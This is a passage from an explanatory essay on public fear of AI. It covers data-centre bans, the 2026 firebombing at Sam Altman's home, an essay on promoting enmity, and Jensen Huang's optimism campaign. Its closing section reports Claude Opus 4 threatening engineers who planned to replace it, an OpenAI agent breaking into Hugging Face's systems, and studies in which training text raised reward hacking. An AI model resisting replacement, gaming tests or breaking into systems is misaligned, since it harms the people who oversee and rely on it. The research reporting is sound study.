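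Local opposition to data centres does badly under either theory. It may slow American companies, but an Ohio town cannot trade its ban for a matching limit in China. A national government could negotiate one, and inspectors could check whether both sides kept to it. Amodei notes that the White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

Fear of China may have more influence in Washington than among the public. The forum essay suggests that AI companies promote the idea of an arms race to win over Congress, while voters worry more about jobs. It expects public anger about jobs to be less risky than mistaken beliefs in Congress, because Congress can pass a bad law more easily than the public can force it to. That argument looks weaker after an election in which candidates competed to attack data centres, since a Congress eager to please angry voters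 can also make mistakes.

### Rules that miss the danger

The Ohio bans are popular, but they are badly aimed if people count them as protection against rogue AI. The 25-megawatt limit applies to a building's electricity use, whether its computers train a frontier model or store hospital records. It doesn't cover a dangerous model running in a smaller building or in another state. The rule may still work as intended for residents worried about noise and bills.

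Rules aimed directly at dangerous models can go wrong too. Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees, but warns that risk assessment is too immature to avoid disputed judgements. Officials under public pressure might block a harmless model after a frightening news story, or approve a dangerous one because it passed a poor test.

The forum essay expresses the hope that everyday grievances will prepare people to care about existential risk. That could happen, since a campaign against a data centre gives people experience of organising and contacts with legislators. But the grievances could also make AI safety a partisan issue, which it has largely not been so far. Newsweek rated members of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security,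 but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. If voters see AI safety and opposition to data centres as one cause, Republican politicians who would have supported safety tests may start to treat them as a Democratic policy.

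## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the argument about hostile speech

At about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a lit Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but injured nobody. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. He was carrying a document about human extinction, which raised the question of whether people who warn about AI share the blame for violence against people who build it.

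### What is known about the attack

The FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, sets out the federal case. Moreno-Gama allegedly reached the headquarters at about 5:00 a.m., hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Officers found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document in three parts:

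- **"Your Last Warning"** stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. It listed the names and addresses of what appeared to be board members and chief executives of AI companies, as well as investors. If he was going to urge others to kill, he wrote, he "must lead by example".
- **"Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction"** discussed the danger of AI to humanity.
- **A letter to Altman**, in case he survived, told him to take his survival as a divine sign to redeem himself.

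Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college on the same day. The complaint only had to show probable cause, and Villalobos notes that it leaves out some of what she knew. The complaint describes the part about extinction in a single sentence, so it doesn't show which arguments persuaded him or where he found them.

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with trying to destroy property with explosives, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. (Federal law counts a firebomb as a firearm.) ABC News' *Man charged with attempted murder after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (2026) reports two state counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard. Newsday (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5, and that they carry 19 years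 to life. Officials had not said by then whether Altman was at home during the attack.

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, calls the incident a targeted attack on Altman. The suspect's public defender, Diamond Ward, calls it "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward also says her client has autism and was in an acute mental health crisis, according to Fox News' *Suspect in Sam Altman Molotov cocktail plot cries meltdown, not attempted murder*. A judge held the suspect without bail.

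The court heard on July 8 that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which treatment can replace prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that the defence was not pursuing this option at the time. Ward said Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19. Such a hearing decides only whether there is enough evidence for a trial, not guilt or motive.

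It is also uncertain whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a search for an unidentified young woman who phoned his San Francisco hotel on April 8 to ask for a late checkout. Police thought she might be a co-conspirator, though the call is weak evidence of that.

Investigators have not tied a later incident of gunfire to anti-AI motives, so it doesn't belong with the firebombing as evidence about hostile speech.

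### Rival explanations

Warnings of extinction are the most obvious explanation, and the defence does not dispute that Moreno-Gama feared AI. Ward told reporters that Moreno-Gama had publicly advocated peaceful measures against AI's danger to humanity. The campaign group PauseAI confirmed that he had joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports PauseAI's statement that he had no role in the group and that none of the messages contained an explicit call to violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, which also warns about AI, condemned the violence, and Discord banned him.

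He posted 34 messages in two years, about one every three weeks, which makes him a minor participant, though he may have read far more than he wrote. The forum's records can show whether anyone there encouraged him to be violent, but not what he concluded on his own from reading that AI might kill everyone.

Altman suggested that hostile journalism had played a part. A few days before the attack, The New Yorker had published a long investigation that touched on some people's concerns about him and his company. The timing supports his suggestion only weakly. Moreno-Gama had been interested in the dangers of AI for about two years, and he checked into the San Francisco hotel on April 6, so the article could have prompted the trip only if he acted on it very quickly. It could still have influenced his choice of Altman from a list of many executives. The complaint doesn't mention the article.

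In a blog post written hours after the attack, Altman published a photo of his husband and their toddler, hoping it would deter the next attacker. He wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". He therefore accepted that there is something to be afraid of, but objected to how some critics express their fear and perhaps to their choice of target.

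Some experts partly blame the industry, arguing that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people feel desperate (Combs, 2026, *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*). This makes some sense, because a man who believes a law could stop a dangerous technology has a reason to write to his representative, and he loses that reason if the technology's developers keep telling him that nothing can stop it. But Cave and colleagues found that feeling powerless over AI is common in Britain, and hardly anyone who feels this way attacks anybody. The complaint also describes a document about extinction and executives but doesn't mention inevitability.

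The industry's talk is also hard to separate from the warnings. In 2023, Altman signed a public statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who feared extinction in 2026 could have got the idea from an activist, a news report or Altman himself.

The defence attributes the attack to psychosis. Moreno-Gama's parents said that he had never harmed anyone and had recently begun to have mental health problems. This explanation is compatible with the others, because a person in a psychotic state may form his beliefs from the ideas around him. Illness could then explain why he became violent, and warnings about AI could explain why he chose Altman's house. If so, he might have attacked someone else had there been no such warnings.

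### What researchers on extremism have found

Anti-technology violence is much older than ChatGPT. In *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Jordyn Abrams traces its modern form to Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who argued that the industrial system was beyond human control and that people were badly adapted to living in it. Abrams distinguishes extremists who aim only to destroy a technology, or all industrial technology, from movements that have other aims but adopt hostility to technology. The scholar Mauro Lubrano found this adopted hostility among insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists, who see technology as one "mega-machine" that must be completely dismantled.

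The document found on Moreno-Gama seems closer to the single-issue kind and narrower than Kaczynski's ideology. As far as the complaint describes it, it opposed AI and the people in charge of AI companies, not industry in general. This matters for prevention because an AI safety law might satisfy a person whose only grievance is the danger of AI, but would never satisfy one who wants to abolish industrial society.

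Abrams argues that anti-technology posts on social media may open a path to violence, and supports this with example cases. Such cases can illustrate the path, but they can't show how many people read the same posts and did nothing, which we would need to know to judge how dangerous the posts are.

GNET also cites a survey study that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This is the most direct evidence that fear matters, but it is only a correlation. For instance, people who distrust every institution might both fear technology companies and approve of violence. Supporting violence in a survey is also very far from committing it. Maese and Ritter's *Youth, Loneliness and Political Violence in the U.S.* reports a Gallup survey in which 16% of Americans thought it "sometimes OK" to use violence for a political goal.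 That is tens of millions of adults, and almost none of them will ever carry out an attack like this one.

Age was the strongest predictor of that attitude, which was most common among adults under 30 and was also tied to feelings of social isolation. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI has also risen fastest in this age group. The overlap in age is worth watching, but nothing suggests that the young people who worry about AI are the same ones who condone violence. General support for political violence may even be falling. A preprint listed in *Political Violence*, from the UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention, reports a decrease in the United States in mid-2026, a few months after the attack. A national decrease could still hide an increase among a small group of people who hate AI companies.

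### What a single attack can prove

If the allegations are true, the attack shows that a person who believes AI will cause extinction can turn to violence because of that belief, and that the danger to AI staff is real. Moreno-Gama allegedly threatened everyone in the building, and his list of addresses put people who had never heard of him at risk.

We can't tell from one attack how often the belief that AI may cause human extinction leads to violence. Rethink Priorities' 2023 poll implies that more than 50 million US adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely. A belief that common can't be enough to make someone an attacker, but it could still be one of several necessary conditions.

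A single attack may suggest that something has made attacks more common, but it doesn't show what. Suppose, for illustration, that such attacks would happen on average once every ten years without extinction warnings and once a year with them. The chance of at least one attack in a given year would then be about 10% without the warnings and 63% with them, so an attack in 2026 would favour the theory that warnings cause violence by more than six to one. But it would equally favour any other theory that predicts an average of one attack a year, including the theory that hostile journalism or executives' talk of disruption causes them.

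Public anger at an industry can evidently precede deadly violence without any talk of extinction. In December 2024, for example, a gunman killed the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare. To isolate the effect of extinction warnings, researchers would need to count threats and attacks across many companies and years, and compare AI firms with equally unpopular firms in other industries.

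### How promoting enmity could lead to catastrophe

Besides leading individuals to violence, hostile speech could damage relations between groups, which is the subject of *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. Enmity is the settled belief that another party is an enemy with whom no mutually beneficial arrangement is possible. The essay contrasts it with conflict, which can be constructive. For example, a union and an employer may fight bitterly over wages while both look for a deal.

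To promote enmity, in the essay's sense, is to draw attention to it in ways that make it more likely. The essay calls this a kind of "hyperstition", an idea that helps to make itself true as people come to believe it. The speaker need not hate anyone or tell a lie. The essay gives examples of increasing intensity, in which Alice talks about the leaders of two groups, X and Y, that have a tense relationship:

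| Intensity | What Alice does |
|---|---|
| None | When someone asks her privately whether the leaders hate each other, she replies that she isn't sure or that the question is one for them |
| Minimal | She once tells a colleague with no connection to X or Y that she thinks they do |
| Weak | She tells a few colleagues who are connected to X and Y |
| Moderate | At a meeting involving both groups, she calls it obvious that each would destroy the other if it could |
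| Strong | In a prominent social media post, she tells X's leader that Y's leader hates him and wants to destroy him |

Alice says the same thing in the minimal and weak examples, but to different people. The essay's advice is therefore mostly about how often, how forcefully and to whom one says that two groups are enemies. The last example counts as strong even if everyone already believes the groups are enemies, because Alice could have spoken more mildly.

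The essay's real example is a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the leaders of AI companies would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could. The essay doubts this, but its stronger objection is that hardly anyone asked whether setting military leaders against AI developers was helpful. One commenter read the post as a warning to political leaders in general about a threat they had overlooked. Someone defending the essay pointed out in reply that Yudkowsky had also criticised Hegseth's position in other posts, so the overall effect was to turn each camp against the other.

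The essay then argues that promoting enmity can lead to conflict, and conflict to catastrophe. Groups that expect to have to destroy each other are more likely to do it than groups that expect to reach an agreement. This could apply to two governments racing to build advanced AI, or to two companies that would otherwise share information about a dangerous fault. The essay also applies this to machines. If engineers are sure that a model is plotting against them, they may shut it down without investigating. If an advanced system expected people to treat it as an enemy whatever it did, it would have less reason to admit a mistake or accept the kind of bargain discussed later.

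The essay's author believes that some activists are increasing the risk of extinction, but argues only that activism can do so in this way, and concedes that the benefits of open discussion may outweigh the harm. The author guesses that perhaps hundreds of people promote enmity around AI to some degree. Many of the essay's observations come from private conversations, so readers can't check them.

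### A game in which belief alone starts a fight

A simple game shows how the middle of the chain could work. Two sides each choose, at the same time, whether to attack or show restraint. The table gives one side's payoffs, and the other side faces the same ones.

| | Other side shows restraint | Other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Show restraint** | 4 | 0 |
| **Attack** | 3 | 1 |

Peace is the best outcome for both. Even a successful surprise attack is worth only 3, perhaps because the attacker loses a trading partner. If one side were certain the other would not attack, it would have no reason to attack either.

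Now let *p* be the chance, in one side's opinion, that the other will attack. Its average payoffs are:

- Restraint: 4 × (1 − *p*) + 0 × *p* = 4 − 4*p*
- Attack: 3 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 3 − 2*p*

Restraint is better when 4 − 4*p* is greater than 3 − 2*p*, which is true only when *p* is below one half.

| Believed chance of attack | Payoff from restraint | Payoff from attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
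| 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |

Suppose that both sides put the chance at 0.4 and keep the peace. A famous commentator then persuades each of them that the other is hostile, and their estimates rise to 0.6. Attacking is now the better choice for both, even though neither wanted a fight or has become greedier or better armed. Both attack, which lowers each side's payoff from 4 to 1 and makes the commentator seem to have been right.

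The commentator may not even have to persuade them. If X ignores the rumour but thinks Y believes it, X should expect Y to attack, and so X should attack too. A public post can therefore be more dangerous than a private remark, because everyone who reads it knows the other side can read it too.

Public statements can also make people think an attack is less likely. After the firebombing, PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute rejected violence, and Altman acknowledged that fear of AI was justified. Each side gave the other some reason to think the attacker did not represent a wider group. Five months later, the leaders of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown, so they could evidently still agree with their critics after the attack.

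The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a side that was attacked while showing restraint lost 4 points instead of getting 0, the expected payoff of restraint would be 4 − 8*p*, and restraint would be the better choice only if *p* was below one sixth. When a side believes that defeat means extinction, even a modest suspicion can lead it to strike first.

With some other payoffs, beliefs don't matter. If a surprise attack were worth 5 instead of 3, the expected payoff from attacking would be 5 − 4*p*, which is always more than the 4 − 4*p* from not attacking. Kind words would not prevent that fight, but changing the payoffs through inspections or penalties could. The essay's argument is therefore strongest where both sides would prefer peace if they could trust each other. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that a misaligned superintelligence has no such preference, in which case talk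 of enmity would not be what made it dangerous.

### When a warning protects its hearer

The main reply in the comments on *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* is that enmity can be one-sided. If A treats B as an enemy and B doesn't suspect it, someone who warns B is describing a danger that already exists.

The same game supports this reply. Suppose the real chance of an attack is 0.8 but B believes it is 0.2. B shows restraint, expecting an average payoff of 3.2, but averages only 0.8. If a true warning raised B's estimate to 0.8, B would attack and average 1.4, which is 75% more, so keeping quiet for the sake of good relations would have harmed B.

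The warning still does harm when it leads B to attack instead of showing restraint: A's average payoff falls from 3.2 to 0.8, and the two sides' total falls from 4.0 to 2.2. A false warning is worse because it also hurts B. If the real chance of attack is 0.2 and B comes to believe it is 0.8, B's payoff falls from 3.2 to 2.6, and B will usually be attacking someone who meant no harm. B loses as much from a false warning as it gains from a true one, so people who give warnings need to be right more often than wrong for B to benefit on average.

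Suppose B can also defend itself and get 2 whatever the other side does. Restraint is still best while *p* is below one half, but above that, defence is best. At 0.8, B would get 2 from defending itself and 1.4 from attacking. Altman can hire guards without treating every critic of OpenAI as a potential arsonist, and Anthropic can protect its models from theft without sabotaging anyone else's. A warning is much safer if it comes with a defensive measure its audience can take.

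Some commenters think enmity can be useful. One argues that a side facing one-sided hostility should return it, because an opponent who has been attacking without consequences then has a reason to negotiate, but admits that this may lead to open warfare instead. Another imagines a group that is harming others while sincerely believing it is helping them. The victims might benefit from enmity if it would rouse them to act and polite disagreement would not. Social Change Lab's British trial gives this some support, since it found a link between anger and action. A third commenter replies that enmity might also hurt the victims, because the other group becomes harder to convince of its mistake and may fight back and win, and both groups waste effort on the fight.

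### The cost of softening the truth

Avoiding enmity can also mean withholding facts that people need. One commenter considers it obvious that relations between Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei go beyond ordinary competition. Policymakers attend AI summits assuming that company leaders can work together about as well as other business leaders, and some plans for governing AI depend on this. If they can't, those plans may fail, and people who knew but kept quiet would be partly responsible. The commenter adds that audiences may stop trusting a speaker who chooses words for any purpose other than telling the truth.

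The essay doesn't ask anyone to lie, and its scale of examples suggests a compromise. Someone could tell a summit's organisers that two chief executives are unlikely to cooperate, and propose an agreement that doesn't depend on their goodwill. A viral post about how much they hate each other would add little. The compromise works less well when voters have to make the decision, because the only way to inform them is in public.

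The sharpest disagreement in the comments is about whether AI developers are enemies. One commenter argues that no compromise is possible with people who insist on building something that will probably destroy humanity, and that they have to be stopped. Others reply that even countries at war negotiate, and that bitter enemies have agreed to ban chemical weapons. One of them distinguishes between saying that people are doing something terrible and saying that they are terrible people. Developers who hear that they are terrible people may conclude that they have nothing left to lose, and a friend who might have talked them out of their work may decide that they can't be persuaded.

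The first commenter answers that persuading individual researchers achieves little, since others will take their jobs. That is a good argument for a law that binds all AI companies, but a much weaker one for hating their employees. Another participant would support imprisoning people who get rich by building such systems, but still calls violence a line that is "very dangerous to cross". The document found on Moreno-Gama allegedly called for killing AI executives, but this participant's position shows that people can demand very harsh laws against AI development without doing that.

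## The AI industry's campaign for optimism

Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which supplies the chips for much of the AI industry. Many company leaders would like the public to be less afraid of their products, but Huang also argues that fear of AI makes AI less safe.

### From a podcast to Washington

In January 2026, on the podcast No Priors, Huang described a "battle of the narratives" between people who expect AI to benefit society and people who expect it to degrade or destroy it. TechSpot reports that he thought it "too simplistic" to dismiss either side, but blamed "very well-respected people" for spreading stories about the end of the world. When 90% of the messages are pessimistic, he said, they scare people away from investments that would make AI safer and more useful. (The 90% seems to be a figure of speech.) He also said no company should ask governments for more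 regulation, and called the intentions of those that do "deeply conflicted".

In the spring, Huang argued that warnings about AI do harm if they discourage graduates from becoming software engineers and the country then needs more engineers. Ma (2026), in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*, reports that he supported guardrails on AI but called it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of an existential threat or the loss of half of all entry-level jobs.

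By July he was addressing policymakers. Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* quotes him calling predictions of the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and urging them not to let "science fiction" drive policy. He advised them to consult more than "one or two" chief executives, and suggested that some companies wanted "regulations to their advantage". He thought the greater danger was that fear would keep workers and companies from using AI.

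In September, Huang told CBS News that there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that a few weeks earlier Huang had only called such predictions unscientific, which is a claim about evidence rather than probability. He had also said then that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control.

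Others in the industry and its political allies have bought advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reports that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, planned a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal rather than state regulation. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in the Trump White House, started a separate $100 million campaign for the administration's AI agenda, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. Concern about AI in Pew's surveys barely changed between 2025 and 2026, but the surveys can't show whether it would have risen without the advertising.

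### Three messages called optimism

People use the word "optimism" for at least three messages about AI, and each asks something different of the listener.

| Message | What it asks the listener to do | How it could backfire |
|---|---|---|
| The danger is unreal | Stop worrying about catastrophe and oppose rules meant to prevent it | If the message is false, nobody prepares |
| The danger can be managed | Pay for safety work, check that it succeeds and stop if it fails | Listeners may assume that someone else is doing the work |
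| The benefits are worth pursuing safely | Support both AI development and safeguards, and accept delays that the safeguards require | Listeners may become impatient for the benefits |

When Huang gives a figure of 0%, he tells people that the danger isn't real, at least for this decade. At other times he treats it as real but manageable. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang would close labs whose experiments are unsafe, and that he cited civil and criminal liability for rogue agents. On December 2 he called for stronger safeguards on AI agents, including continuous monitoring and minimum permissions, according to EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C* (2026).

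These messages are hard to reconcile. An investor who puts the chance of extinction at zero has no reason to spend money on preventing it, though he might still pay to stop an agent from leaking customers' data. Huang's complaint that fear takes money away from safety makes more sense if AI poses a serious danger that the money could help reduce.

### The argument in its strongest form

Huang has made his case in pieces, in interviews and on conference stages. The strongest version would go roughly like this:

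1. AI becomes safer mainly through engineering. Huang compares it to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.
2. Such engineering needs money, skilled people and experience with real users.
3. Investors, graduates and customers provide these things only if they expect AI to be worth the trouble.
4. Predictions of doom lower that expectation, even when the predictions are wrong.
5. Safety engineering therefore gets fewer resources, and AI stays more dangerous than it had to be.
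6. Frightened governments also pass rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't, which leaves fewer competitors to develop something safer.

Past mistakes give the fourth step some support. 龙 (2026), in *黄仁勋发声：“AI末日论”是“不讲科学的哗众取宠*, lists predictions that Huang cited as failures at a summit in September. They included the replacement of radiologists within five years and the belief that GPT-2, an early language model, was too dangerous to release. A medical student who believed the prediction about radiologists might have chosen another specialty, and Huang says radiologists are now needed more than ever.

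But Huang's list is weaker evidence about extinction. One of his examples, the prediction that AI would write 90% of code within a year, was wrong mostly about timing, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. The fact that AI hasn't killed everyone yet is also weak evidence, because we would almost certainly have survived to the end of 2026 whether the risk of extinction by 2030 was 0% or 10%.

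The comparison with cars can also support the opposite conclusion. Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* alarmed Americans about how manufacturers designed cars. The next year Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards. Alarm and engineering both helped make cars safer, and Americans went on buying them.

The fifth step is the weakest, because fear could reduce total investment in AI while increasing the share that goes to safety. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on AI, of which 2%, or $200 million, goes to safety. After a public scare, its budget falls to $9 billion, but it raises the safety share to 3%. Safety spending then rises to $270 million. At a 3% share, safety spending would fall below $200 million only if the scare cut the original budget by more than a third.

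### Has fear reduced spending or use?

No published study appears to measure whether fear of AI has raised or lowered spending on safety. The best evidence comes from individual companies, including Nvidia.

In July, Nvidia launched an alliance with companies such as Dell, Adobe and CrowdStrike to develop security tools for AI. TechCentral.ie's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance to improve AI safety* (2026) describes this as a response to recent security breaches, including one in which an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In late September, when warnings about rogue agents were prominent, Nvidia released a platform for controlling AI agents. One part, OpenShell, restricts the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Another, Sentry, runs on separate processors and is meant to stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to escape.

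These products count against the claim that alarm drives money away from safety, as does Anthropic's decision to move more than 100 employees to safety work while its chief executive was giving public warnings. But this evidence is limited, because Nvidia was responding to actual break-ins, which would have worried its customers even without warnings of extinction. Product launches also don't show how much a company spends on safety, or what it would have spent if there had been less alarm.

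There is some evidence that public hostility affects investors. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) cites a note in which the investment bank Jefferies told clients that setbacks to data centres were "sapping confidence". This supports Huang's case only weakly, because opponents of data centres mostly object to bills, noise and water use. Investors also seemed untroubled by Anthropic's training delay.

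Fear has not stopped people from using AI either. saanyaojha's *AI has a PR problem* cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters had used an AI tool such as ChatGPT in the previous two or three months, and 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, so at least 13% were in both groups. More people might use AI if they were less worried, and a hospital or bank may be more cautious than someone asking a chatbot for a recipe. But such widespread use would be surprising if warnings were scaring large numbers of people away from AI.

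Huang's point about engineers is plausible but hard to confirm. Ma cites figures from the hiring site Indeed that show rising demand for software engineers. Rising demand would make a shortage harmful, but it doesn't show that warnings have caused one.

### Who gains from fear, and who gains from calm

In the CBS interview, Huang said that leaders who stir up fear must have "ulterior reasons", though he did not know what they were. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Huang suspects they want relief from existing laws. In July he had suspected them of wanting new laws. A company could want both if it hoped to replace its present liability with a lenient new law. Amodei's position fits this explanation poorly, because he wants states to remain free in most areas to go beyond a federal minimum.

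The worry about rules that favour large companies is reasonable. A mandatory $10 million audit would cost a company with $50 billion in revenue 0.02% of that revenue, but it would cost a company with $50 million a ruinous 20%. Legislators can avoid the problem by exempting small companies. New York's law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same audit would cost less than 2%.

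Huang has interests too, since Nvidia sells more chips when its customers build faster, and it has fought the export controls that Anthropic supports. Axios notes that Huang's good relationship with the Trump administration has coincided with major policy wins for Nvidia, including permission to resume exports of some AI chips to China. His interests are mixed, however. Hong (2026) observes in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* that protection against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips. Nvidia also supplies both Anthropic and OpenAI, which gives Huang a reason not to offend them.

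We learn less from a statement when the speaker would profit from making it whether or not it was true. This applies strongly to Huang's reassurance and somewhat less to Amodei's warnings, which may attract recruits and customers but have also come with a delayed model and disputes with the Pentagon and the White House. People can make sacrifices for a sincere belief and still be wrong, so we can't determine how dangerous AI is from either man's motives.

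### A case for hope that keeps the warnings

Some people in the AI safety community also want more hopeful stories about AI, but they accept that AI could cause a catastrophe and want the warnings to continue. They complain that films, books and campaigns show people what to avoid but seldom what to work towards, such as better cancer treatment or a personal tutor for every child. They expect a picture of success to attract talented people to safety research, win public support for safeguards and give rival countries a shared goal.

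Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, which would favour warnings over hopeful stories. Supporters of hopeful stories reply that those experiments involved small gambles with known odds, unlike the future of AI. This is a fair reason to doubt that the finding applies, but it isn't evidence that hopeful stories work better.

Medicine may be the best subject for a hopeful message. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 18% of Americans expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42% expected a negative one. But 57% expected a positive effect on medical research. A campaigner could therefore begin with a benefit that most people already expect.

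However, hopeful people might be harder to mobilise. According to *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, people who focused on AI's risks connected regulation more closely with their politics and emotions, while those who focused on its opportunities judged regulation more by its content. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that a hopeful message would make anyone less active.

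### What climate research supports

Much of the case for hopeful stories rests on an analogy with climate change. The psychologist Per Espen Stoknes argues in *What We Think About When We Try Not to Think About Global Warming* that constant talk of disaster produces guilt, denial and disengagement. Supporters also cite Oxford research that found a disaster framing in more than 80% of climate news stories. That figure covers only what journalists wrote, so it doesn't show whether readers reacted with denial or would have cared more about a cheerful article.

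A later experiment, published in 2024 by Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues, gives the analogy mixed support. They tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions increased information sharing the most, by 12.1%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation did the most for policy support, but raised it by only 2.6%. None of the 11 methods increased the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for real trees, and several reduced it. So gloom did not simply paralyse people, but it did not get them to do the harder work either.

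Research on health offers limited support for hopeful messages. In a 2012 review of earlier experiments, Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff found that messages about the benefits of healthy behaviour were slightly better than messages about the costs of unhealthy behaviour at getting people to do things such as exercise or quit smoking, with a correlation of about 0.08. These messages also promoted something the listener could do that day. Voters have no equivalent action to take on AI, so a hopeful message would have to give them one as well as describe a good future.

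More recent climate work combines hope and fear. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 Americans to read a factual climate report, a letter from a stranger in the future or a letter from their own future child. The study can show whether it matters who the letter is from, but it can't isolate the effect of hope because both letters described one good future and one bad one.

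### Experiments on hopeful messages about AI

No experimental study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how a hopeful message about AI, on its own, changes opinion. In each experiment that Hoes and Gilardi ran in 2024, one group read only headlines about AI's benefits, but their article gives effect sizes only for the headlines about extinction.

Participants in the third study rated AI as more capable of producing benefits than catastrophes, and rated the benefits as more likely. If many people already believe this, another article about medical breakthroughs may not change their minds much.

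A better experiment would randomly assign people to read that the danger isn't real, that engineers can manage it, or that the benefits are worth pursuing safely, with a neutral text for comparison. It would then ask whether they supported a safety test that delayed a promising new medicine by six months. The three messages might make people equally hopeful but lead to very different answers.

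## Whether writing about dangerous AI makes AI more dangerous

AI models are trained on warnings about AI, because developers take much of the training text from the internet. In tests before its release in 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers who were going to replace it. Euronews (2026) reports that Anthropic traces this behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil". If Anthropic is right, writing about dangerous AI may help make AI more dangerous.

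### How a model could learn what an AI is expected to do

During pretraining, a model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the correct tokens become more probable. Given the text "The engineers tried to shut down the computer, but the computer", a model trained on a lot of science fiction might continue with "locked the doors". A model trained mainly on printer manuals would be more likely to write "did not respond".

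A pretrained model can continue almost any text. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant by training it on example conversations, rewarding the answers they prefer and usually telling it that it is an AI. In situations the examples don't cover, the model may fall back on what its pretraining text suggests an AI would do, which is how self-fulfilling misalignment would work.

A model can adopt a behaviour from a description of an AI, without seeing examples of that behaviour. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on text saying that the chatbot Pangolin answers in German and that the company Latent AI makes Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

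Hu and colleagues at Anthropic found something similar with reward hacking, exploiting flaws in a test to score highly without doing the task properly. They trained models on documents stating that Claude often does this. In the largest model, these documents roughly doubled the rate of reward hacking, according to *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about the study. Documents stating that Claude never reward hacks lowered the rate.

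### Models trained from scratch on different text about AI

Hu and colleagues trained existing models on a concentrated set of special text, whereas in real training such text is scattered through a huge collection of web pages. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to real training by training models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which makes it far weaker than the leading commercial models. It was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining.

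The main comparison was between four models:

- **Unfiltered:** ordinary text, including whatever it happened to contain about AI.
- **Filtered:** the same text without most documents that mentioned AI or evil non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the web text.
- **Misaligned AI added:** ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave.
- **Aligned AI added:** ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face similar temptations and behave well.

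Other AI models wrote the synthetic documents in the style of news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots, and included an explanation of the AI's choice. In many of the positive documents, the AI considered a harmful action and then rejected it.

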